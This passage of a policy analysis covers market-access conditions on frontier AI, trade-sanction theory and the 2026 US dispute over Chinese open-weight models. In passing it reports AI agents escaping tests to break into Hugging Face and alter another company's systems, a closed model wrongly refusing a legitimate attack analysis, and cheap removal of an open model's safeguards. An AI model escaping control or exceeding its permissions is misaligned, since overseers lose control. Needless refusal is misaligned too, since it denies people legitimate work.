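American developers have a lot of revenue to lose outside the United States. About a third of Anthropic's 2025 revenue came from other countries, according to 东方财富网's *Anthropic IPO文件显示 Anthropic 2025年约三分之一营收来自美国以外市场* (2026), a Chinese news brief on the company's stock-market filing. Sacra's *Anthropic*, a company profile, gives quarterly revenue from the same filing that adds up to about $33 billion for the first nine months of 2026. If the foreign share has held, about $11 billion of that came from abroad.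 If the EU accounted for only a quarter of the foreign revenue, Anthropic earned nearly $3 billion there in nine months, many times what testing could plausibly cost.

Chinese developers earn far less. MiniMax, which is listed in Hong Kong, took in $117 million in the first half of 2026, and 60.8% of that, or $70.8 million, came from outside mainland China, as 卜 reports in *MiniMax上半年收入同比暴增283%*. Its gross margin was 17.9%. If its foreign sales were as profitable as the rest, they brought in about $25 million a year after the cost of serving customers, and its American sales brought in less. A developer in that position would not spend $100 million on one model's compliance to keep its present sales.

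It might do so for future sales. MiniMax's founder said in August that revenue was running at over $800 million a year, according to Caijing's *透视大模型双雄中报* (2026). At the same margin and foreign share, the yearly profit from abroad would be about $87 million. MiniMax loses roughly three dollars for every dollar it earns, so it depends on investors who expect growth. Losing a rich market could frighten them well before it affected the accounts.

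Zhipu, MiniMax's main listed rival, had revenue of 954 million yuan (about $142 million) in the same half-year. Huxiu's *国产大模型双雄，狭路相逢智谱胜？* (2026) describes it as still exploring sales abroad, so a threat to close the American market would mean little to it today. Neither company reliably represents the whole Chinese industry. An analyst quoted by Caijing says neither is in the industry's top tier by revenue, and Alibaba and ByteDance can pay for AI out of much larger businesses.

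Foreign markets' pull on Chinese developers may also be weakening. MiniMax's revenue from mainland China grew more than fivefold in a year, while its foreign revenue grew a little over threefold. The second premise therefore looks sound for American developers facing European rules but doubtful for Chinese developers facing American rules, the case that matters most for leakage.

### Complying, splitting the product or leaving

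Italy has restricted two foreign AI developers' access to its market over data protection. In March 2023 its data-protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT there. OpenAI restored it about four weeks later, after adding privacy notices, an age check and a form for objecting to the use of personal data. In January 2025 the same authority questioned DeepSeek, a Chinese developer whose chatbot is free. DeepSeek replied that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it, and the authority ordered a block. OpenAI had a growing European business to protect and could meet the demands cheaply, while DeepSeek had hardly any European revenue at stake.

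When a developer does comply, it may apply the standard everywhere, because keeping two versions of a model costs more than keeping one. A provider of a hosted model can easily turn a filter on for French users and off for Brazilian ones, but it cannot easily take precautions during training for only one of those markets when both use the same model. Rules about testing and security during training are therefore more likely to spread to other markets than rules about what a model may say.

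The list of signatories to the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI models shows which developers expect to gain from complying. The list the European Commission published in August 2025 included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon. Meta refused to sign, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. No leading Chinese developer was on the list.

Other companies have held products back from the EU:

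- Google opened its Bard chatbot to American and British users in March 2023 but did not launch it in the EU until July, after questions from the Irish data regulator.
- Apple brought its Apple Intelligence features to American iPhones in October 2024 and to European ones about five months later. It blamed the EU's Digital Markets Act, a competition law for the largest online platforms.
- Meta's licence for the image-reading models in its Llama 3.2 family, released in September 2024, gave no rights to people or companies based in the EU. Europeans could still use products that others had built with them. Meta complained of unpredictable regulation and kept a similar exclusion for Llama 4 in 2025.

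Privacy and competition rules caused most of these delays, and none of the rules limited training. The companies kept developing the same models for other markets. This is discouraging for a government trying to stop leakage, because a developer can stay out of a market for months, or withhold one product there for years, without changing how it develops its models.

A developer that leaves can look for customers in third countries, where it may cut its prices and take business from home-market developers that bear the full cost of the rule. It can also give its models away. Just Security's *Amid the Open-Source AI Debate, America Needs a New Theory* reports that Chinese models made up 41% of downloads over the past year on Hugging Face, the model-sharing website, and that developers have built more than 200,000 models from Alibaba's Qwen family. The article argues that the strategy of denying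 China American technology and markets has reached its limits. Downloads bring in little money, as the article partly concedes, but they keep a developer influential, which may be what its government values.

### Barrett and Nordhaus on trade penalties

Whether companies stay or leave also depends on what their governments decide, and economists have studied how governments make such decisions in environmental treaties. Barrett's *International Cooperation and the International Commons* starts from free riding. Every country gains if all cut pollution, but each gains more if the others do the cutting. No authority can force a country into a treaty, and punishing countries that stay out usually hurts the punishing countries, so a threat to punish is often not believable.

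Trade sanctions can make it in a country's interest to join an agreement once enough of its trading partners have joined, an effect the OECD described in the ozone treaty. Barrett (1997), in *The strategy of trade sanctions in international environmental agreements*, therefore pairs sanctions with a minimum participation clause, so that no government has to act alone. In his model, the threat of sanctions can bring about full cooperation without members ever having to restrict trade. Similarly, when Russia threatened to break the ozone treaty's limits, other members hinted that they would restrict its trade, and by Barrett's account the hint was enough to deter it.

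In Barrett's analysis, leakage helps make a threat to restrict trade believable. If production moves to outsiders whenever members cut back, members have their own reason to stop buying from outsiders. The ozone treaty had this advantage, but an American AI cap might not, because leakage would probably be small in the cap's first year or two. Shutting out foreign models would then do American users some harm and prevent little leakage, and foreign governments could recognize this and doubt the threat.

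Barrett considers sanctions fair only against free riders, meaning countries that want the benefit without contributing to it. For countries that see no benefit, he suggests payments to make the threat of sanctions acceptable. Many governments doubt that frontier AI is dangerous enough to justify a cap, and would say they see no benefit from one.

Nordhaus (2015), in *Climate Clubs*, put numbers on a similar idea. Members of his club adopt a minimum carbon price and charge a uniform tariff on everything they import from non-members, whatever its carbon content. He modelled 15 regions, each of which joins if that serves its own interest. His worked example for the United States assumes a carbon price of $25 a tonne and that the other high-income countries have joined:

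| Billions of dollars a year | Joins, no tariff | Stays out, no tariff | Joins, 4% tariff | Stays out, 4% tariff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of cutting emissions | −11.9 | −0.3 | −11.9 | −0.3 |
| Climate damage avoided | 10.7 | 7.3 | 10.7 | 7.3 |
| Effect on trade | 0 | 0 | 36.7 | −15.6 |
| Total | −1.2 | 7.0 | 35.5 | −8.6 |

The United States is $8.2 billion a year better off staying out if there is no tariff, but $44.1 billion better off joining if there is one. Most of the change comes from the tariffs it could charge the remaining outsiders.

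None of the 15 regions joins a climate club unless non-members face a tariff. At a carbon price of $25 a tonne, a 3% tariff is enough to capture all the possible gains, and at $50 a 5% tariff captures nearly all of them. At $100, even a 10% tariff does not bring in every region, because many would rather pay it than cut emissions so deeply. With medium tariffs, the world's average carbon price is lower when the club aims for $100 than when it aims for $50. By analogy, an AI club that demanded a near-halt to frontier training could achieve less than one that demanded testing and security.

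### Why the models fit AI poorly

Nordhaus's club penalizes all of an outsider's exports. He found that duties based on the carbon content of goods, which resemble the EU's border charge, do little to persuade countries to join. A market-access condition on AI is similarly narrow. The United States imported about $440 billion of goods from China in 2024, so a 2% tariff on them would collect nearly $9 billion. By comparison, MiniMax and Zhipu together had worldwide revenue of about $260 million in half a year. Salib recommends threatening to throttle trade in general, which is much closer to Nordhaus's club than any rule about AI products.

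The club's tariffs also benefit the countries that charge them, at least while the tariffs are small, because they raise money and foreign exporters lower their prices to keep customers. Excluding an AI service raises no money and takes a product away from domestic users, so members would again be tempted to leave enforcement to others.

The most serious problem is an excluded country with a large market of its own. Suppose China had 40% of the world's spending on AI, the United States and its treaty partners 30%, and everyone else 30%. If all other countries closed their markets to it, a Chinese developer would still have access to 40% of the world market, while a developer from a country with 2% of spending would lose access to 98%. Eichner and Pethig (2015), in *Forging a Global Environmental Agreement through Trade Sanctions on Free Riders?*, modelled two groups of countries that differ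 in fuel demand and environmental damage. They found that an embargo on free riders can hold a treaty together, but can also be unnecessary, ineffective or counterproductive, depending partly on how different the groups are.

China could draw third countries away from the treaty by offering access to its market to those that stay out. Barrett's logic would then apply to both groups, since each country prefers the group that includes most of its trading partners, and the world could split into two stable blocs. Nordhaus's model cannot produce this result because he allowed only one coalition. He considered this natural for a climate treaty, and it also kept the computation manageable.

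A government may also have reasons to stay out that the models omit. In Nordhaus's example, the United States would refuse to join the climate club if it valued staying out at more than $44 billion a year for reasons unrelated to trade or climate. Governments that want AI for their armed forces may well value staying out that much.

Nordhaus assumed that outsiders do not retaliate, and proposed amending trade law to forbid retaliation. *Boon or Bane?*, a later study that models retaliation, notes that most earlier work made the same assumption.

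### Retaliation and American pressure on EU digital rules

Foreign governments could retaliate against industries other than AI. OpenAI and Anthropic do not offer their services in mainland China, so Beijing could not punish them much by closing its AI market. It could instead target Apple, which earns more than $60 billion a year in Greater China, or restrict exports of raw materials. In April 2025 China answered American tariffs by requiring export licences for several rare-earth metals and the magnets made from them, and Ford had to stop production at its Chicago plant for a week in May. China announced wider controls that October. Under this pressure, the United States agreed to a truce in which it suspended a rule extending its technology export restrictions to subsidiaries of blacklisted companies, and China suspended the new controls for a year.

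A government can also withhold models developed in its country. In June 2026, the US Commerce Department blocked foreign access to Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 within days of their release, after officials reportedly found ways around their safeguards (Chow, 2026, *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic’s newest AI models over security risks*). The order forced a shutdown of the models. The department lifted the limits on 30 June after a review (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). Its stated reason was security, and the order was not a punishment, but it showed foreign customers that Washington could cut them off within days. A government planning to exclude some American models would have to expect to lose access to the ones it wanted to keep.

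China has so far leaned toward supporting open-source AI. Xi Jinping urged developers to encourage open source in July 2026, although The Wire China suggested soon afterwards that Beijing might now need to limit open-weight models.

The best evidence on retaliation against rules for digital services comes from the American campaign against the EU. In February 2025 President Trump signed a memorandum that threatened tariffs over foreign digital taxes, fines and regulations affecting American companies. The pressure then escalated:

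- In August 2025 Trump threatened new tariffs, and limits on chip exports, against countries whose digital rules he considered discriminatory.
- In September he threatened a trade investigation after the Commission fined Google €2.95 billion over its advertising business.
- In November Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told EU ministers that relief from steel and aluminium tariffs depended on changes to their digital rules.
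- In December, after the EU fined the social network X €120 million, the US Trade Representative named European companies that could face restrictions, including the French AI developer Mistral. The State Department then barred Thierry Breton, a former commissioner and an architect of the EU's digital laws, from entering the country.

The EU made some concessions in an August 2025 joint statement on trade with the United States. It promised not to charge online services for using telecoms networks, and both sides agreed to address "unjustified digital trade barriers". In November the Commission proposed delaying the AI Act's rules for high-risk uses, such as hiring and credit scoring, by up to 16 months. American pressure may have contributed, but dozens of large European companies had asked for a pause that summer, and the technical standards for those rules were late.

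The core of the EU's rules survived. The Commission went ahead with the fines, and in January 2026 it opened an investigation of Grok, the chatbot on X. Its powers over general-purpose models began on schedule that August. Washington's position had weakened in the meantime, because the Supreme Court ruled in February 2026 that the emergency law behind the broadest of the 2025 tariffs did not authorise tariffs. The administration had to rely on other laws, some of which require an investigation first.

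Canada gave way much faster than the EU. Trump broke off trade talks on 27 June 2025 over a Canadian tax on digital services, and the Canadian government withdrew it two days later, just before the first payments were due. The United States buys about three quarters of Canada's goods exports, but only about a fifth of the goods the EU sells outside the bloc. Two cases can't establish a rule, but they suggest that a large market can keep a digital regulation in place under American pressure, with some delay and softening, while a small and dependent one may not be able to. A British or Canadian condition on frontier AI would be very exposed to such pressure unless other countries adopted it too.

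### Protectionism and the cost to home users

Excluded developers and their governments will say that safety is a pretext for helping domestic companies. The suspicion is reasonable, because home developers gain whenever a competitor leaves, whether or not its models were dangerous. American officials already make this complaint about the EU's Digital Markets Act. By 2024 the European Commission had designated seven companies under the act, six of them with American parents. EU officials reply that the thresholds are based on size and that the seventh company, ByteDance, is Chinese. Since only a few countries have frontier developers, almost any AI threshold would produce a similarly lopsided list.

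A home government can best answer the charge of protectionism by binding its own companies first. If it already caps domestic training, it is placing a heavy burden on its national champions, so the policy is hard to explain as an attempt to favour them. It can also publish the standard that models must meet, let independent testers apply it, and admit any foreign model that passes. The rule would gain some trust the first time a domestic model failed the test and also had to leave the market.

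The contents of the standard can still favour home companies. Large American laboratories could lobby for rules that match their existing procedures, and a foreign developer with different but equally good methods would have to adopt those procedures. This kind of favouritism is harder when a standard specifies what a model must not be able to do than when it specifies the size of a safety committee.

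Excluding a foreign model would raise prices and reduce choice for home users. Suppose local businesses send 12 billion requests a year to a foreign model at 0.2 cents each, and the cheapest domestic equivalent costs 0.6 cents. If they all switch, they pay $48 million more. If domestic developers then raise their prices by 0.2 cents because they face less competition, users who send them another 100 billion requests pay $200 million more. Most of the extra cost would fall on people who never used the foreign model, and the money would go to the companies that the rule was accused of protecting.

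Supporters of a condition can reply that foreign models may be cheaper partly because their developers left out safeguards, just as a factory without filters makes cheaper steel. That argument applies only to the savings from omitting safeguards. Chinese models may be cheap mainly because they are small and efficient, or because their developers are selling at a loss to win customers. Users would lose those savings with no gain in safety.

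The government can reduce users' losses by giving them notice and letting them keep existing models for a while. Users also lose little if most foreign developers comply. Before the rule takes effect, the government could ask developers whether they would comply and compare their answers with their sales in the home market. If few earn enough there to make compliance worthwhile, the rule would in effect be a ban, and the government should estimate users' losses on that basis.

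## Banning by origin or testing for safety: the US dispute over Chinese models

A safety condition can resemble a ban if few foreign developers meet it, but they can still gain entry by making their products safer. An origin-based ban removes that option because it excludes products by the country they come from. American officials, companies and researchers argued over both approaches in the second half of 2026, after the Chinese start-up Moonshot AI released a model called Kimi K3. The United States had no cap on frontier training, so the spread of Chinese models was not leakage from an American rule. The dispute is still the best available guide to how a ban or a test would work if the country had such a cap.

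### The release of Kimi K3

Moonshot began offering Kimi K3 on 16 July and published its weights on 27 July. The model has 2.8 trillion parameters, scored near the top of industry benchmarks and cost far less than comparable American models, according to Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models*. On 22 July Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said that Moonshot had built K3 by distilling Anthropic's Fable model on an industrial scale, using export-controlled Nvidia servers in Thailand (Stout 2026, *Open Models, Closed Minds*). Within hours Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions. Moonshot denied distilling other companies' models, and the AI researcher Nathan Lambert doubted that Fable 5 had contributed much, given the timing.

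Parts of the administration had wanted to restrict Chinese models since 2025, and Kimi K3 revived the effort. The table combines the options in the Just Security article with those in *中国AI放大招后，美政府被曝要下黑手* (2026), in which the Chinese news site 观察者网 summarizes reporting by Axios.

| Option | What it would do | Could Moonshot avoid it with a safer model? |
|---|---|---|
| Entity List designation | Require licences for American exports to the company | No |
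| Supply-chain rule from the Commerce Department | Stop American companies from hosting Chinese models or using Chinese APIs | No |
| Emergency economic powers | Restrict commercial dealings that involve Chinese models | No |
| Ban on government use | Keep Chinese models out of federal systems | No |
| Executive order on liability | Allow use only by companies that ensure security and accept liability for data leaks | Partly, since a safer model would expose its users to less liability |
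| Warnings or compulsory disclosure | Discourage companies from using Chinese models | Probably not |

The Commerce Department had circulated a draft supply-chain rule in 2025, but officials who feared that regulation would stifle innovation stopped it.

Some of these options are weaker than they sound. Stout notes that an Entity List designation restricts exports to a company but does not stop Americans from downloading its models. Two American coding platforms, Cursor and Windsurf, have integrated Zhipu's models even though Zhipu is on the list. The emergency powers law exempts informational materials, and courts relied on that exemption when they blocked parts of the 2020 restrictions on TikTok. Stout expects rules on services and transactions to survive in court more easily than a ban on a free model file.

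### The security case against Chinese models

A former State Department official sets out the case in Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict*. In tests by the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), one DeepSeek model complied with every request for help with hacking and online scams, while comparable American models refused nearly all of them. The security company CrowdStrike found that DeepSeek-R1 became up to 50% more likely to write code with severe flaws when a prompt touched on topics the Chinese Communist Party considers sensitive.

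A test can detect faults like these, and a developer can correct them. The argument for judging a model by its origin is that some risks would not show up in a test. In June 2024 the Commerce Department banned antivirus software from the Russian company Kaspersky because Russian law could compel the company to help the intelligence services, however well the product worked. That reasoning fits a hosted Chinese service, whose provider can change the model or read customers' data at any time. It fits downloaded weights less well, because the developer cannot alter a copy that runs on American servers, although it could have trained a hidden behaviour into the model beforehand.

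The former official nevertheless opposes an immediate ban, because it could not recall weights that people had already downloaded and, without published evidence, would look arbitrary to allies. The official proposes testing Chinese models, publishing the results, using them to set standards for all models, and only then restricting hosting. An annual budget of $60 million would let CAISI do this regularly.

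The proposed standards would test models for resistance to attack, hidden backdoors and ideological alignment with a foreign adversary. Few American models would fail the ideological test. The former official expects no current Chinese model to come close to meeting the standards, so they could work much like an origin-based ban.

### What two House committees found

The House committees on Homeland Security and on China opened a joint investigation in April 2026 and published their report, *Beijing's AI Playbook*, on 20 November. The House Homeland Security Committee describes requests for documents and briefings from three American companies, closed roundtables with agencies, industry and academics, and classified briefings. The committees' Republican chairmen, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, present the companies as examples, so their answers do not measure how common Chinese models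 are in American business. Accounts by IANS in *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) and Bot Mutiny in *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) give the details:

- Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on American servers. One handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and another summarises about 250,000 support cases and calls.
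- DoorDash, a food delivery company, had deployed 25 families of Chinese models that each cost at least $5,000 to run. Replacing one of them could take six months, but the company could drop most of the others almost immediately.
- Anysphere, which makes Cursor, built its flagship Composer 2 model on a Moonshot model. The public learned this only after an outside developer identified it.

Airbnb and DoorDash had paid nothing to any Chinese developer. DoorDash spent at least $125,000 on computing for its 25 families, and none of that money reached China. A ban on such use of Chinese models would therefore take almost no revenue from the laboratories that trained them. It could protect American companies from flaws in the models, but it would hardly slow the Chinese laboratories' next training runs.

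This may change as Chinese developers start to charge. Kimi K3's licence requires any company that sells access to models and has annual revenue above $20 million to reach a separate agreement with Moonshot before using the model commercially. A rule against hosting Kimi K3 in the United States would cut off whatever Moonshot earns from these agreements, whose terms are not public.

The committees are more worried about dependence on Chinese models. They compare the models with network equipment from Huawei and ZTE, which small American carriers kept buying despite official warnings until Congress had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace it. DoorDash's answer weakens the comparison, since a company can usually change models faster than a carrier can replace radio masts. But a model's origin can be harder to identify than a mast's, because another company can build the model into its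 product under a new name, as Anysphere did.

The report also covers harm that an American ban would not prevent. In September 2026 an American developer found that Zhipu's newest open-weight model could build complete cyberattacks on its own. The model's safeguards originally refused about 95% of harmful requests, but it cost an estimated $4,400 to cut that rate to between 3% and 6%. Several South Korean banks suffered break-ins that autumn, and according to public reports the attacker used a Chinese open-source tool running on a DeepSeek model.

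The chairmen's twelve recommendations include barring Chinese models from federal systems, federal contract work and high-risk functions in critical infrastructure, with a narrow waiver process for the federal ban. They also propose systematic testing of Chinese models, penalties for illicit distillation, and an "AI bill of materials" that would list the models inside a product. Private companies outside those areas could apparently keep using Chinese models. Most of these measures protect American users and agencies, and only the penalties for distillation would directly affect how Chinese developers build their models.

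Their plan to support American open-weight models, partly with access to federal computers, could take customers from Chinese developers in countries where no American ban applies. If the government also capped frontier training, it would have to exempt the subsidised models or accept that they might trail the Chinese ones, as they do now. In the ranking that the committees reviewed, the best American open-weight model came tenth, behind six Chinese models.

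### The companies defending open models

American companies that use or profit from open models answered the July reports with two letters. The first, on 22 July, came from the start-up investor Y Combinator and 178 other founders and companies. They warned that cutting off start-ups would be "a tax on intelligence", because foreign competitors would keep the same models, according to JP Schnapper-Casteras of the Atlantic Council. Nearly half of the founders who answered a survey cited in the letter used open-weight models in their products. Nvidia, Microsoft, Dell and other large companies published the second letter on 24 July, arguing that open models strengthen competition and may improve safety because more people can examine them. OpenAI signed it a few days later.

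Many of the signatories have money at stake. Nvidia sells chips to whoever runs the models, and start-ups want cheap models. But the signatories had a good example in the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI agents that had escaped from a test. When Hugging Face asked an American closed model to analyse the attack, the model's safeguards wrongly classified the request as hacking and blocked it. Hugging Face then ran GLM 5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu, on its own computers. A ban on Chinese models would have denied Hugging Face that tool without affecting the American model that had caused the damage.

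Schnapper-Casteras also asks where a ban would stop. An American start-up might improve a Chinese model, and a European company might then host the result. A ban on every model derived from a Chinese one would reach products made largely by Americans, but under a narrower ban a Chinese model could return under another name after a little extra training.

The companies propose nothing to reduce leakage. Elly Rostoum of the think tank CEPA notes that, in their letter, the large companies ask the government not to treat distillation in general as theft, and to deal with unlawful copying through narrower legal and commercial rules. If American developers were under a cap, open models and easy distillation would help foreign laboratories make up for the development that the cap prevented.

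### Anthropic's position and the federal review

Anthropic did not sign the letters, and some observers accused it of wanting a ban to protect its business. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied on 27 July that the company had never advocated a ban on open-weight models as a category. Anthropic asked the government to keep powerful chips from authoritarian states, stop industrial-scale distillation, and require safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. Amodei's main worry about open models is biological attacks, because an attacker with a capable model might quickly make a dangerous virus, while a vaccine programme takes years. He wanted models tested before release to settle how serious that danger is.

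The first two requests bear on leakage more directly than any rule about the American market, and they would also help Anthropic against its cheapest competitors. The Just Security article on Kimi K3 suggests that a policy against distillation would in practice admit open models from American and French companies and exclude Chinese ones on unproven allegations. It proposes that companies take complaints about stolen technology to the International Trade Commission, which can bar infringing products from the American market after hearing evidence.

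The administration set up its own safety review that summer. The government has withheld the framework, a seven-page document dated 31 July, despite a lawsuit seeking its release, so the public knows little about it. It is voluntary and apparently leaves out open-weight models, as Mark MacCarthy, who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, points out in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (2026). He gives the example of Muse Spark 1.1, a closed Meta model that got onto the internet during a test and altered another company's systems. Meta plans to publish the weights of the next version, which could then escape the review that the closed version would face.

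### One test for every model

MacCarthy instead proposes a market-access condition for every sufficiently capable model, foreign or domestic, open or closed. Models would have to pass tests for cyberattack, biological weapons and escape from human control before companies could offer them in the United States. The government could later withdraw a model if further testing found a fault. Chinese companies might object to an American agency testing their models, but China already requires developers, including foreign ones, to submit models to its internet regulator before offering them to the public. The Chinese review also checks political content, so the two systems are comparable only in requiring testing before release.

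Testers can work fast enough to inform decisions on market access. CAISI tested DeepSeek-R1 within a week of its release in 2025, although the results stayed inside the Commerce Department for months. In 2026 CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute assessed Kimi K3 together and published their findings within days. Moonshot offered the model as a hosted service for eleven days before publishing the weights, and testers could have used that time. If a developer publishes the weights on the first day, a refusal of market access comes after people have downloaded them.

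A harder problem is deciding whether to test models with their safeguards in place or removed. Zhipu's newest model refused about 95% of harmful requests as published, so it might have passed a test in that form, but anyone with a few thousand dollars could then have removed the safeguards. If examiners removed the safeguards before testing, they would learn what an attacker could obtain, but every open-weight model with dangerous abilities would fail, whether it came from Zhipu, Meta or Nvidia. A test that treated all countries alike could still shut the most capable open models out of the market, which is the outcome the industry letters were written to prevent.

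MacCarthy answers the claim that testing open models is pointless because users can strip out their safeguards. MacCarthy argues that users can do the same to closed models, through fine-tuning or distillation, and that this is no reason to leave safeguards out. But only a hosted model's provider can cut off someone who does this.

### Whether a government can ban a published model

The most common objection to a ban is that nobody can recall published weights. MacCarthy quotes the AI reporter Tony Peng, who argues that weights spread around the world within minutes, so a ban would stop only law-abiding American companies and researchers. MacCarthy compares this to the slogan that outlawing guns leaves guns only to outlaws, and notes that governments ban guns anyway. People who want a forbidden model would have to get it from a platform like Hugging Face or run it on servers rented from a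 company like Amazon, Google or Microsoft, and American law applies to all of these. The model would survive on the dark web, but ordinary companies would avoid it.

This argument is largely convincing for the home market. Airbnb runs its Chinese models through American service providers, which would have to obey. Size also helps, because Kimi K3 takes up 1.4 terabytes even at half a byte per parameter, and few people own computers that can run it. Smaller models would be much harder to control.

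The reply does little about dangerous development abroad. MacCarthy accepts that American law cannot easily reach foreign data centres and users, and relies on cooperation with other governments, especially China's, to cover them. Rostoum also favours rules that would bind both the United States and China, including testing standards and emergency hotlines between laboratories and governments, because a catastrophic failure would hurt both countries.

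### Leverage in talks with China

MacCarthy argues that a market-access condition covering all models would strengthen the American position in talks with China about AI safety, which the two governments had planned to begin in September 2026. By leaving open models out of its review, the United States lets the main Chinese products in without asking for anything in return. Washington could also offer to lift an origin-based ban in exchange for concessions, but only the Chinese government could negotiate that. Under MacCarthy's condition, Moonshot could gain access by meeting the standard, without waiting for a treaty.

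Chinese developers' small American sales would give the United States little leverage, but the Chinese government may care about more than sales. The House committees report that China's State Council has directed the building of an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence". If Beijing wants American companies to build on Chinese models, exclusion would hinder that goal even if the developers lost no revenue, and Beijing could tell its laboratories to accept the safety tests.

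It is uncertain how much Beijing would concede for the right to export its models. *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster, 2026) argues that China has not decided how to balance openness against control, although Xi Jinping called for both in July. The House committees add that Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models. Since Beijing may keep its best models at home, it would probably not concede much to be allowed to export them.

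Even a Chinese promise to pass the tests would cover only released models. To reduce leakage from an American cap, the talks would have to produce rules about training in China. Washington could offer access to the American market, among other things, in exchange.

### Where the dispute stood in December

The United States had no general ban on Chinese models in force at the start of December 2026. In mid-November the administration was considering a milder measure that would make companies publicly disclose their use of Chinese models, according to a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post, *Donald Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*. Disclosure would let officials discourage use without angering industry or Beijing. Customers would learn where a model came from but not whether it was safe. President Trump met Xi in Shenzhen the same week and struck a warm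 tone, which makes a ban look less likely for now.

Congress was concentrating on government purchases. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) describes two proposals, neither of which was law by mid-October. The China FIREWALL Act would stop federal agencies from buying Chinese models or software built on them. Section 1651 of the Senate's defence bill would bar the Defense Department from using models associated with ten named Chinese developers, or models substantially derived from those models by fine-tuning, distillation or merging. These rules could also affect private sales, because a software company that wanted to keep both federal and private customers might drop Chinese models altogether. Both proposals would restrict models by origin, while the separate bills on frontier AI would apply tests to models from any country.

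By late November, chip controls and OpenAI and Anthropic's crackdown on distillation were still slowing Chinese developers more than any other measures. New rules had extended the chip controls to overseas data centres. The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026) reports that the combination was delaying flagship releases such as Zhipu's GLM-5.5. Anthropic said its defences had cut the amount of reasoning text that distillers could extract by 90% to 99%, but had also lost it some sales and disrupted legitimate users. It also warned that distillers would move to less protected American services unless other providers adopted similar defences.

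## How AI services could get round a market condition

A ban on Chinese models, or a safety test that they failed, would achieve little if Americans could easily keep using them. The third premise of the case for border measures is that the home government can block services delivered over the internet as well as goods.

AI services are harder to stop at a border than physical goods. Steel enters Europe by ship, train or lorry, and customs officers can hold it until the importer produces the right papers. Refrigerants are easier to hide, and smugglers moved thousands of tonnes of them, but they still had to carry every cylinder across a border. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites a network that also got advanced chips through, using falsified shipping papers to smuggle at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips between October 2024 and May 2025, until the US Department of Justice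 broke it up. A request to a foreign AI model crosses the border in a fraction of a second, encrypted, among billions of other messages, and the provider needs no premises in the home country.

The government therefore has to act through enforcement points, which are businesses within its reach that a foreign service must pass through. The table lists the main routes round a condition and the enforcement points that could act on each. The last column matters if the condition is meant to put financial pressure on the foreign developer.

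| Route | Enforcement point | What it would miss | Would the foreign developer still earn money? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Using a hosted model from a disguised location | App stores, internet providers, payment firms | Free accounts, foreign payment cards | Yes, from paying users |
| Buying access from a reseller | Payment firms, cloud providers | Resellers abroad that use many small accounts | Yes |
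| Using a product that conceals its model | The product's seller | Small sellers outside the country | Yes if the model is hosted, usually not if it is open-weight |
| Downloading open weights | Model-hosting sites, cloud providers | Existing copies, private computers | Usually not |
| Using a model trained on the excluded model's outputs | The new model's developer | Training that nobody recorded | Only from selling the outputs |
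| Having the work done abroad | The business that buys the work | Freelancers, small contracts | Yes |

### Italy's block of ChatGPT in 2023

A user can disguise their location with a virtual private network (VPN), which passes their internet traffic through a computer in another country so that it appears to come from there. Many people use VPNs for ordinary reasons such as security at work, so a government can't treat VPN use alone as evidence of evasion.

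OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy for four weeks in spring 2023. Because OpenAI did the blocking itself, the case concerns evasion by users when the provider cooperates. *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024) compared more than 36,000 users of the code-sharing site GitHub in Italy, Austria, France and Spain over the four working days before the block began and the four after.

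On the first working day of the block, Italy's search interest in VPNs, which Google scores from 0 to 100, was 52 points above its estimated level without the block. The gap shrank over the week, averaging 21 points. Use of Tor bridges, hidden entry points to a network that conceals users' locations, rose by about 9%. The search data show that people wanted a way round the block, but they don't measure how many found one.

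The block on ChatGPT in Italy had no significant effect on programmers' overall output. Programmers may have got around it, or they may not have much needed ChatGPT, which was four months old and often wrong about code. The results give the second explanation some support, because less experienced programmers were about 10% more likely to produce something in the first two working days of the block. An early version of the study, Kreitmeir and Raschky's *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023), reported that software releases fell by about half for two days, but the larger study replaced that version.

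Financial analysts seem to have obeyed the block more, likely in part because many employers forbid VPNs and Tor on their computers, as Kreitmeir and Raschky point out. Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *The impact of generative AI on information processing*, ran analysts' reports through software that detects AI-written text. Italian analysts used AI less during the block and issued fewer earnings forecasts than foreign analysts covering the same companies, and forecasts became less accurate.

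An earlier paper from the same group, *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI* (2023), found that Italian companies more exposed to ChatGPT underperformed less exposed ones by around 9% during the block. That seems too large an effect for the temporary loss of one chatbot, so investors may have feared a longer ban.

### DeepSeek after the 2025 restrictions

DeepSeek cooperated much less than OpenAI had. When Italy's data-protection authority acted on 30 January 2025, the app was already gone from Apple's and Google's stores, and DeepSeek said it had removed the app, according to Bird & Bird's *The Garante imposes a definitive limitation*. The website still worked. People who had already downloaded the app could keep using it, as Longo reported in *Deepseek, here's how the Privacy Guarantor wants to block it (for real)*.

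Italians were still visiting DeepSeek more than a year later. Semrush's *Top Websites* (2026), an April 2026 web-traffic ranking, estimates that DeepSeek's site received 3.4 million visits from Italy, slightly more than Microsoft's Copilot. That made it the seventh most visited AI site in the country, although ChatGPT had 27 times as many visits. The order may have reduced DeepSeek's traffic, but testing that would require comparing Italy with a similar country that did not restrict it. Global Trade Alert's *Italy* (2025), an entry in a database of trade measures, lists no revocation date for the restriction.

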